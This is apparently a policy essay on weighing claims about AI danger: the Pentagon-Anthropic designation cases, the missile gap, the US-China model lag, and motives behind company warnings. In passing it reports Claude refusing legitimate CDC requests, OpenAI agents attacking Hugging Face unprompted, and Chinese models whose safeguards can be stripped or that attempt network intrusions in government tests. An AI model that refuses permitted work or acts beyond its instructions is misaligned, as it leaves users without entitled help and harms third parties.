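The department's own lawyers told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If the department feared this, no contract could have removed the danger. That weakens another defense the department could offer, that a signed contract would have removed the danger by removing the restrictions.

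The email is stronger evidence of pretext than the six-month delay, as likelihood ratios illustrate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official who truly feared sabotage would send such an email 5 percent of the time, and one using the designation as punishment or leverage would send it 50 percent of the time. The email then makes the odds of pretext ten times higher. If the first official would allow a transition period 80 percent of the time and the second 90 percent, the delay raises the odds by only an eighth.

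The government also kept working with Anthropic. On April 7 the company announced a program to use its new Mythos model for cyber defence, and had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. Ten days later Amodei and White House officials discussed how they might collaborate. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model.

The distinction between the White House and the Pentagon does not resolve the inconsistency, because the National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department. Lin's March 26 injunction suspended the government's measures but did not oblige anybody to use Anthropic's products. Mythos may have been too useful to ignore, but the government did not explain why it would bring a suspected saboteur into such sensitive work.

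Lin ruled that the three actions were unlawful retaliation for speech, that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and that the designation was arbitrary and went beyond what the law allowed. She added that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The government's best case

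Commanders can't base plans on a supplier that may withdraw its consent. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to one of the restrictions. If that is accurate, an officer might have had to wait mid-operation for Anthropic to respond. The limits were purely contractual, so Anthropic couldn't have blocked the system remotely, but a military still has good reason to avoid contracts that its officers may need to breach.

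Claude can also refuse a request by itself. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic fixed the problem, and there is no sign that the agency suspected malice, but if Claude refused a request on a battlefield, people could die before anyone fixed the problem. Lawfare criticised the designation as legally unsound but accepted that the government had legitimate worries about Anthropic's reliability.

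In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the argument about command on behalf of the America First Policy Institute. He was the only outsider to file a brief for the government in the Washington appeal. He agreed with Lin that invoking national security must not end judicial review, but objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

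Judges are also poorly placed to second-guess the military, because they know less about its operations than the department does and a mistake could be catastrophic. On April 8 the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation, which was made under a different law. According to MeriTalk, the court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial management of military technology during an active conflict. The order settled who would bear the risk of error while the case continued, so it is weak evidence about whether the department's fear was real. The judges also traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

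Two of the three judges sounded sympathetic to the department at the hearing on May 19. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas suggested the department would still have an unpredictable model even if the angry rhetoric and the supposed kill switch were set aside. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, put more weight on trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

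These are sound reasons for the department to change suppliers, but they do much less to justify cutting Anthropic off from every agency and contractor. The concern about unpredictability also applies equally to the suppliers that replaced Anthropic.

### The second designation

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation two to one. Katsas wrote for himself and Rao that the department had "ample support" for seeing the continued use of Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

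Hegseth had based his March determination on two laws, each with its own definition of a supply chain risk and its own route to court. Much depended on these definitions, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but it quotes the ruling at length. The majority held that the 2018 law is about "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", and that to "manipulate" a system could simply mean to control it, with no hostile purpose. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk for being willing to enforce contract terms that the department finds unreasonable.

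| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Conduct covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Acts that sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
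| Must there be a hostile purpose? | Yes, according to Lin | No, by two votes to one |
| Result | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful (September 25) |
| Position in late November 2026 | Set aside | In force; request for rehearing pending |

The D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), which appeared the same day, attributes the designation to the refused contract terms, not to the company's speech. The two courts therefore disagree about motive, not only about the wording of two laws. Knowing who appointed the judges doesn't resolve that disagreement. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Biden appointed Lin, but a Republican president also appointed Henderson, who dissented.

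Under the broader definition, the danger is a supplier that openly limits what the military may do. Hegseth named that danger on February 27, when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael's email is very hard to explain if the danger is covert sabotage, but it makes sense under this definition because a new contract would have lifted the limits. The late memo also matters less, since everyone already knew about the restrictions. On this reading, the department was fairly honest about its main grievance. The claims about backdoors and shutdowns still have no support, however, and this reading doesn't explain the wider ban.

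"Supply chain risk" is too broad a term, as "AI risk" was when we looked for a baseline. It suggests spies and malicious code to most people, but the D.C. Circuit lets the department apply it to a contract dispute. Officials can therefore use the frightening meaning in public and then defend only the mild one in court. A reader has to establish which danger an official claimed at the time before comparing that claim with the official's conduct.

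Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's judgment can't remove the second designation, because the D.C. Circuit has sole jurisdiction over it. The government told the appeals court in September that the two designations are "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't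 overturn risk designation* (2026).

### Anthropic's interest in the dispute

Anthropic markets itself as the careful AI company, and a public fight over autonomous weapons advertised that image. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had grown since the designation. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had protected the company for most of that time. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei also attacked a competitor, dismissing the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon agreement as "safety theater".

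Anthropic's conduct mostly matches its stated reasons. It risked a contract worth up to $200 million by refusing, and told the court that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. That estimate helped its case, but the threat to its government business was real, and Hegseth had stated it beforehand. The company had also accepted most military uses, so it wasn't simply posing as an opponent of war.

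Only one of Anthropic's two refusals rests mainly on a technical assessment. Amodei said that autonomous warfare was beyond what "today's technology can safely and reliably do". Tests could support or refute that claim, and it should change as the models improve. His objection to mass surveillance is largely about law and democracy, so it would remain, and might grow stronger, if Claude became perfectly reliable. If Anthropic still refuses autonomous weapons after good evidence shows that its models can operate them safely and reliably, a reader should conclude that values or reputation explained that refusal too.

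### What the court records can't settle

The public learned about Michael's memo because Anthropic sued and the government filed its whole record openly. Anthropic first saw the factual basis for its designation in the litigation. Most official claims about AI never lead to this kind of disclosure. Nobody can sue over a speech, a smaller supplier might not have been able to afford the case, and in other disputes the key documents would be secret. Without such records, an observer can compare officials' public statements with their public acts but will miss private emails that reveal an official's motives.

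Court records also reflect what lawyers chose to contest. A judge who calls a fact undisputed means that the other side offered no evidence against it. An engineer with no stake in the case might have said more about whether tests can find a poisoned model.

Lin decided that the government had broken the law by punishing one supplier, and the D.C. Circuit decided that the department could exclude the same supplier under another law. Neither ruling shows whether military AI is dangerous, but both sides agreed on the most important technical point, that nobody can fully predict what these models will do.

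The department used that point selectively. In January, Hegseth had presented his demand for unrestricted use as realism replacing utopian idealism. By March, Michael was warning that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and the department later defended the designation by stressing how opaque they are. Opaque and unpredictable models are poorly suited to autonomous weapons, as Anthropic had been telling the department. This looks like the double standard that Kaufmann lists among the signs of threat inflation, because the department held the weakness against the supplier but not against the use. The department could reconcile the two positions by arguing that its testing catches ordinary errors but would miss deliberate sabotage, but it gave Lin no evidence of that.

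## Checking claims about a rival: the AI race

Claims about a foreign rival are harder to check than the Pentagon's claims about Anthropic, because the best evidence usually stays secret. They are also easy to inflate. The budgets of armed forces and their suppliers depend on how serious the threat seems, and governments more readily forgive an analyst who overestimates an enemy than one who misses an attack.

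Unequal penalties can inflate an estimate without any dishonesty. Suppose an analyst faces a penalty k times as large for each missile underestimated as for each missile overestimated. According to decision theory, the analyst should report the number that has a k/(k + 1) probability of being high enough. In an invented example, k is 9 and the evidence makes every number from 0 to 200 equally likely. The middle of the range is 100, but the analyst reports 180. If better evidence narrows the range to 0 to 20, the analyst reports 18 under the same penalties.

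### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn the Soviet Union launched the first two Sputnik satellites. According to CIA (1975), American intelligence agencies responded by estimating that the Soviet missile program had "an extremely high priority" and might already be on a crash basis. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was gaining a dangerous lead, which they called the missile gap.

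A secret 1968 review, in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), traces the agencies' joint estimates. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* adds the CIA's own figures and the actual deployment.

| Date of estimate | Source | Soviet ICBMs | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Joint estimate | Up to 500 possible | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | 36, then 100 | End of 1960, then mid-1961 |
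| February 1960 | Joint estimate | 140 to 200 probable | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10 to 25 (still somewhat high) | September 1961 |
| Later historical research | Actual number | 2 | End of 1960 |

The United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during those years.

Several parties gained from the error. The Air Force, which would operate the American missiles, kept its intelligence forecasts above the CIA's throughout. John F. Kennedy, running for president, said in October 1960 that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us in those very decisive weapons". Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. Greg Thielmann, who wrote the Arms Control Association account, thinks it is hard to be sure of the Air Force's or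 the Democrats' motives.

The CIA's director told Kennedy about the differing estimates in July 1960, according to Military Wiki. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day suggests checking whether Kennedy toned down his speeches after his briefing. His October remark suggests that he didn't tone them down much. But the joint estimate still projected 140 to 200 Soviet missiles, so he was repeating something close to the official view.

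The intelligence agencies were truly uncertain about the number of Soviet missiles, because American sensors could follow test flights but not production or deployment. The analyst Sherman Kent wrote in February 1961 that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt that the threat was too important for that. They had also been estimating what the Soviets *could* build until January 1960, when the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, presented a forecast of what they probably *would* build. Until then, people were comparing possible Soviet missiles with planned American ones. The agencies later learned that in 1958 the Soviets had apparently decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for better ones.

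Analysts also reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment didn't mean that there was none. That resembles the circular reasoning Kaufmann warns about, but it was defensible while they could see so little. If 20 launch sites are scattered at random and photographs cover 5 percent of the country, the chance of photographing none of them is 36 percent. If the photographs cover half the country, the chance is about one in a million. The first successful Corona spy satellite flew in August 1960, and Day dates the definitive proof to a mission in late 1961. The range of estimates had been wide because analysts knew so little, and people quoted the top of it because that served their interests.

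### Safeguards inside the agencies

The agencies already had safeguards that sound modern. According to the CIA review, they shared all their evidence, consulted 40 outside missile experts in 1958 and 1959, and invited dissents. But these experts couldn't supply the missing evidence. The Air Force often dissented with higher estimates and the Army with lower ones, which let politicians choose the number they preferred.

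In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, had an outside panel known as Team B examine the same evidence about the Soviet Union as the agency's own analysts. Such exercises can expose hidden assumptions, but the organisers had picked people who already thought that the CIA took too mild a view of the Soviet threat. When the panel found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, it suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway.

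After the Iraq failure, Congress demanded formal standards, and in 2007 the intelligence community adopted Intelligence Community Directive 203. It requires analysts to be objective and independent of political considerations. They must also describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives. These rules address the confusion between "could" and "would", but they don't apply to the politicians who quote the analysts' findings.

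Rules on objectivity do not protect analysts' jobs either. In May 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, weeks after the council had contradicted the administration's account of a Venezuelan gang. Her office accused them of politicising intelligence. Whichever side was right, a directive on objectivity had not kept politics out of intelligence work.

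### How far behind are Chinese models?

"The AI race" combines several claims, and the easiest to test is the size of the American lead. Chinese companies publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, for many of their models. American officials can therefore download a rival's product and examine it, whereas analysts in 1957 had no comparable access.

CAISI, the US government's testing center, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used a statistical model from educational testing in which AI system i solves task j with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θ is the system's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI (2026) rescaled ability so that a 400-point lead means roughly ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed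 about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The lag was about two months by DeepSeek's own data. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but they scored 44 and 78 percent on an unpublished programming test. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, while DeepSeek chose which results to report. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 percent. The lag can be large even when the percentage gap is that small, because both countries' models score close to the maximum on easy tests. China Daily is also state-run and has Khrushchev's reason to make the gap look small.

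CAISI may also have an interest, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on chips and benefits if they seem to work. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results were delayed for months while the department's leaders hesitated. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the department that it had stopped publishing some results on Chinese models.

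A joint test with Britain is harder to dismiss. In July the two governments' institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to defeat, in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos. A speaker could truthfully call it far behind, based on the average, or about three months behind, based on the one complete attack.

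The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published their own assessment on November 20, 2026. The committees had spent seven months on it, using company documents and classified briefings. They conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind the American frontier" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their main public example is a new model from Zhipu, also called Z.ai. An American developer judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, then five months old, at building complete cyberattacks.

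The chairmen's claim of a five-month gap fits the baseline, but it is only a modest correction to the earlier estimate of six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had already put Zhipu's previous model about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. A week after the chairmen's report, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The two accounts are compatible if Chinese companies are closer in hacking than in other skills.

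| Date | Source | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Epoch AI, a research group | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| May 2026 | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 | 8 months (2 by DeepSeek's data) |
| July 2026 | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| November 2026 | House Homeland Security Committee | Under 6 months in critical areas |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Up to 9 months, as a forecast |

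The Select Committee has leaned towards alarm before. In 2025 it said the American lead was probably closer to three months than to the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*. Three months was roughly defensible for DeepSeek's R1, which came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. But it was less than half the average lag that Epoch AI later calculated for Chinese models since 2023, a figure that Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute cited to the same committee.

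The language the House Select Committee on the CCP used in November also went beyond its findings. Its press release was titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), although the chairmen found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good. Their first group of recommendations, "Build the American Alternative", would benefit American developers. The report has a classified annex, so the public can't tell whether stronger evidence supports the committee's language.

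### Is Beijing racing to superintelligence?

A small gap between models doesn't show that China's government is trying to build superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) did much to popularise the idea of a race to build it. He argued that AI could match human researchers by about 2027 and then improve itself rapidly, and that whoever led then could gain a decisive military advantage. He wrote that American laboratories were so badly protected that China could steal their work, and he expected the US government to take charge through a national project. He wanted the US to lead by a year or two rather than a month or two, partly so that researchers could pause for perhaps six months to make the technology safe.

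Critics replied that the essay helps create the race it describes. They drew on Sears's finding that when governments treat a danger to everyone as a matter of national security, rivalry tends to defeat joint action. If Washington starts a crash program because it expects Beijing to start one, Beijing gains a reason to start one. They also objected that Aschenbrenner called this course inevitable without seriously considering a negotiated pause. Their historical argument is weakened by Sears's definition of failure, which includes failing to deal with the threat and so makes part of the link true by definition. The critics also have yet to show that Washington and Beijing would agree to a pause.

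Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and Stephen Cave warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could raise the risk of conflict and encourage developers to cut corners on safety, even if no race was under way. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued there was little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to reach superintelligence first.

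Later testimony supports him on that point. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the Select Committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and public services rather than pursue artificial general intelligence. Spending fits that account. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in three years, while four American companies planned $650 billion for 2026 alone, or about nine times as much per company per year. However, Chan attributes the difference partly to export controls and scarce capital, so low spending may reflect what Chinese companies can afford more than what they want. DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk of pursuing general intelligence, and Beijing is running what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like" program for chips, which would help with either goal.

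Chinese officials have also acknowledged extreme risks. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) found a Chinese standard that tells companies to be cautious with any model that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. The same standard bans content that undermines the socialist system. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements acknowledging such risks, so their collection can't show how widespread the concern is. A secret state program would also leave few public traces. The public evidence counts against a government race to superintelligence, but it is weaker than the test evidence on the gap between models.

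### Would safety rules cost the lead?

Nobody seems to have measured how much safety rules slow developers down relative to foreign rivals, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea. A 30-day government review before each release would delay every model by 30 days, so an eight-month lead in released models would shrink to about seven months and stay there. A rule that slowed research itself by 10 percent would shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in under seven years, if Chinese companies kept their pace. Their pace might slow too, because some of their progress comes from training on the outputs of American models.

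The estimated lead over a rival affects the argument about regulation. A 90-day review looks tolerable if the lead is eight months but reckless if it is three, so anyone opposed to regulation has a reason to quote the smaller estimate.

Chinese companies also accept some delay for safety. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to finish safety tests. But CAISI found that the previous version answered sensitive biological questions far more often than American models did, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Chinese developers probably carry a lighter safety burden, but Chan attributes their lag to computing power and money, which suggests that safety rules are not the main factor in who leads.

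Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that race claims cause harm by loosening risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone must act. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found modern risk analysis. Even during the arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies, and some AI safety organisations, now invoke a race with China to replace such limits with vague standards of their own. Armed forces that adopt unreliable systems as a result could become weaker against China.

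The precedent is narrower than they suggest, since Starr's limit applied to power stations, not warheads. Their statement that AI "is not itself a weapon" is also harder to defend now that models can break into networks unaided. But their main point, that having a rival close behind doesn't make an unreliable system more reliable, still holds.

### The case that the rivalry is real

The rivalry can be dangerous even if Beijing has no interest in superintelligence. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that governments should judge what Chinese systems can do, not only how far behind they are. A model doesn't need to be the most advanced to help an attacker. The joint test showed that Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself, and nobody can recall a model after publishing its weights. The House chairmen report that someone could strip the safeguards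 from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach South Korean banks.

Military and commercial competition is well documented too. FDD (2026), an institute that advocates a tough line on China, describes the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek in its healthcare system and notes that the Pentagon listed Alibaba and Baidu as Chinese military companies. Healthcare is not a weapons use, but Chan, who is more sceptical about the race, agrees that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for attack and defence. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts more than 100,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which gives China influence over software used around the world.

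These facts justify testing Chinese models, defending networks and keeping some foreign software out of sensitive systems. They don't establish that the United States must reach superintelligence first or drop its own safety rules. Good evidence could also become harder to get. The House chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it does, American testers won't be able to download them, and estimates of the gap will again depend on secret sources and China's unverified claims.

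## Do companies warn of danger because it pays?

In 2026, left-wing writers, venture investors and some academics all argued that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI warn of catastrophe because they benefit from doing so. Armed forces and their suppliers can gain from a threat from abroad, but critics accuse AI companies of gaining from a threat they build themselves. The critics disagreed about how the warnings benefit the companies, and each version can be checked against different evidence.

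### Three accusations

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that warnings about AI advertise its power. If AI can wipe out civilization, he writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." He thinks the warnings help sell AI, "intentional or not", and that the danger may still be real. His claim is therefore more about the warnings' effect than the motive behind them. A company that warned in order to advertise would stress its product's power, hide its own lack of control, and stop warning once fear began to put customers off.

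The technology critic Paris Marx says the warnings also distract from present harms. In *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (2026), Marx contrasts talk of extinction with a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account without telling the authorities, and a second account stayed open. Interviewed for Democracy Now!'s *Hyperscale* (2026), Marx called the extinction story "a very effective way to distract from the real harms". *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) makes a similar case, and Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), in Jacobin, argues that the warnings serve as both advertising and distraction. A company that wanted to distract people would say little about present harms and resist rules on them.

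David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which leading firms shape rules for their own benefit. He thinks the company uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily meet, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026). Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, gives examples in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026): safety tests that only rich firms could afford, paperwork that would overwhelm a ten-person start-up, and export controls on chips. A company with this aim would favour rules with high fixed costs and resist exemptions for small firms.

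| Accusation | What a company would do if it is true | What a sincerely worried company would do |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings advertise power | Stress power and hide failures; stop when warnings hurt sales | Admit failures; keep warning when it costs money |
| Warnings distract from present harms | Ignore present harms and oppose rules on them | Accept rules on present harms too |
| Warnings win rules that shut out rivals | Back costly rules that cover small firms | Aim rules at the most capable models, including its own |

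The accusations partly conflict, because a company that wants to distract regulators hopes for no rules, while one that wants to shut out rivals needs them. The investor Gavin Baker complains that the warnings are bad for business. According to Kahn, he blames Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for turning the public against AI, which increases opposition to data centers. Serazio and Baker could both be right if a story about AI's limitless power attracts investors but also leads voters to block data centers.

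Some accusations are also predictable. When Amodei called for binding rules in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse him of marketing and of locking in Anthropic's dominance. An accusation that a critic would make about any proposal is little evidence of a company's motives, just as a warning that a company would issue regardless of the facts is little evidence of danger.

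### What an interested speaker can still convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker and listener want different things.

In the simplest version of the model, the speaker knows the true risk, θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener hears a message and chooses a level of caution, a. The listener's loss is (a − θ)², so the listener wants caution to match the risk. The speaker's loss is (a − θ − b)², so the speaker wants caution to exceed the risk by b, the speaker's bias.

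Exact statements can't survive. A speaker who knew that the risk was 0.4 would report 0.4 + b, the listener would learn to subtract b, and the speaker would then add more. Only vague messages remain, each covering a range of risks, and the listener responds to each with the midpoint of its range. At the border between two ranges the speaker must find both messages equally good, or the border would move. That requires the border plus b to lie halfway between the two midpoints, which makes each range 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest range has width w, then N ranges fill the scale when:

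Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since w has to be positive, the number of usable messages is at most the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.1, two messages are allowed because they give 0.4, but three give 1.2, which is too high. The lowest range is (1 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.3 wide, so the speaker can say only "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). The listener responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. When the true value is exactly 0.3, the speaker wants a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. With b = 0.25 or more, two messages aren't possible, so the listener learns nothing from the speaker. With b = 0.01, seven messages are possible.

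So a speaker with a stake in the answer can still be informative if the stake is small enough. A listener learns most when the speaker argues against a known interest. If a speaker is biased towards alarm, "low" narrows the risk to the bottom 30 percent of the scale, while "high" leaves the other 70 percent open. If the speaker is equally biased towards calm, "high" means the top 30 percent and "low" means anything below that.

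An AI company's bias could run either way. Advertising and a wish to shut out rivals would push it towards alarm, while fear of lawsuits, nervous customers and strict regulators would push it towards calm. These interests may partly cancel, leaving b small and the company's statements fairly informative. But the model assumes that the listener knows b, and nobody outside Anthropic does.

The model also assumes that the speaker knows the true risk. This is roughly right for near-term capabilities. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that the big laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on later ones months ahead. But the assumption is wrong for extinction, because the companies have no measurement of that risk to report or conceal.

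### People who gave up money

A costly signal avoids the problem of cheap talk. Suppose giving a warning brings the speaker a benefit B, such as fame, and a loss C. A speaker who doesn't believe the warning gives it only if B is greater than C. A believer also values being heard, by an amount V, and so gives it if B + V is greater than C. Only believers give the warning when C is between B and B + V. A chief executive may lose too little by publishing an essay to show belief this way, but someone who resigns can lose a great deal.

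Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. According to Alexander, refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI later dropped the threat to departing employees' equity, but he could not have counted on that. He went on to found a nonprofit to warn about AI, which was unlikely to earn him as much as he had risked.

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic, two months before his equity would have vested, fits the same pattern. Alexander thinks the equity was probably worth millions. Coxon could have kept all of it by waiting until November to speak out, so either he thought the delay mattered or he cared unusually little about money. Fame might make up for some of the loss, but few resignation posts become famous, so he couldn't have counted on it.

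Departures still give a lopsided sample, because researchers who leave for a better salary or because the danger seems overblown don't make headlines. Alexander mentions "dozens" of other departures over safety, but without knowing how many people left in total and why, nobody can tell whether alarm is common among insiders.

Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic team leader who backed Coxon, stayed at the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger admitted in his reply to Coxon that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He wrote this less than two months before the company filed to sell shares. The admission would be an odd way to advertise, because a buyer might want a powerful product but not one whose makers admit they can't yet control its successors. Hubinger apparently didn't lose his job over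 the reply, though, so it is a weaker signal than a resignation.

### Alexander's case against the accusations

In October 2026 Alexander called all three accusations "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly stupid.

Amodei's best evidence that he doesn't warn of danger for profit is his history. On October 27, 2013, he took part in a debate about the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, and others. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he hoped the growing number of organisations working on advanced AI could cooperate on safety. He also hired a policy adviser, Page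 Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money.

The 2013 debate took place seven years before Amodei founded his company, which counts strongly against the idea that he invented his fears for profit. The 2017 proposal is also recognisably the plan he put forward in 2026.

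But a person can hold a belief sincerely for years and still choose when to publicise it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to learn much from. By September 2026 he thought it essential, for two technical reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Those are real changes in the evidence, but Anthropic had also moved to the front of the industry by then, so the timing fits a commercial motive as well.

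Selection by investors can produce a worried industry even if everyone in it is honest. Investors spend vast sums only on founders who expect AI to become extremely powerful, and people who expect that are more likely to fear it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 100 would-be founders expect extremely powerful AI. Ten of those 20 fear it, and so do five of the other 80. If investors fund only the 20, half of the funded founders are afraid, compared with 15 percent of the original group, even though the danger is the same.

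Alexander partly answers this with evidence from outsiders. The 2024 AI Impacts survey found widespread concern among researchers, most of them academics, and Yoshua Bengio had no tie to a major AI company when he turned to activism in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton is a weaker example, because he worked at Google until he quit that year to speak about the danger. Alexander compares the survey with the views of a few executives rather than with a matching survey of company staff, so he shows that many outsiders are worried but not that they are "just as concerned" as insiders.

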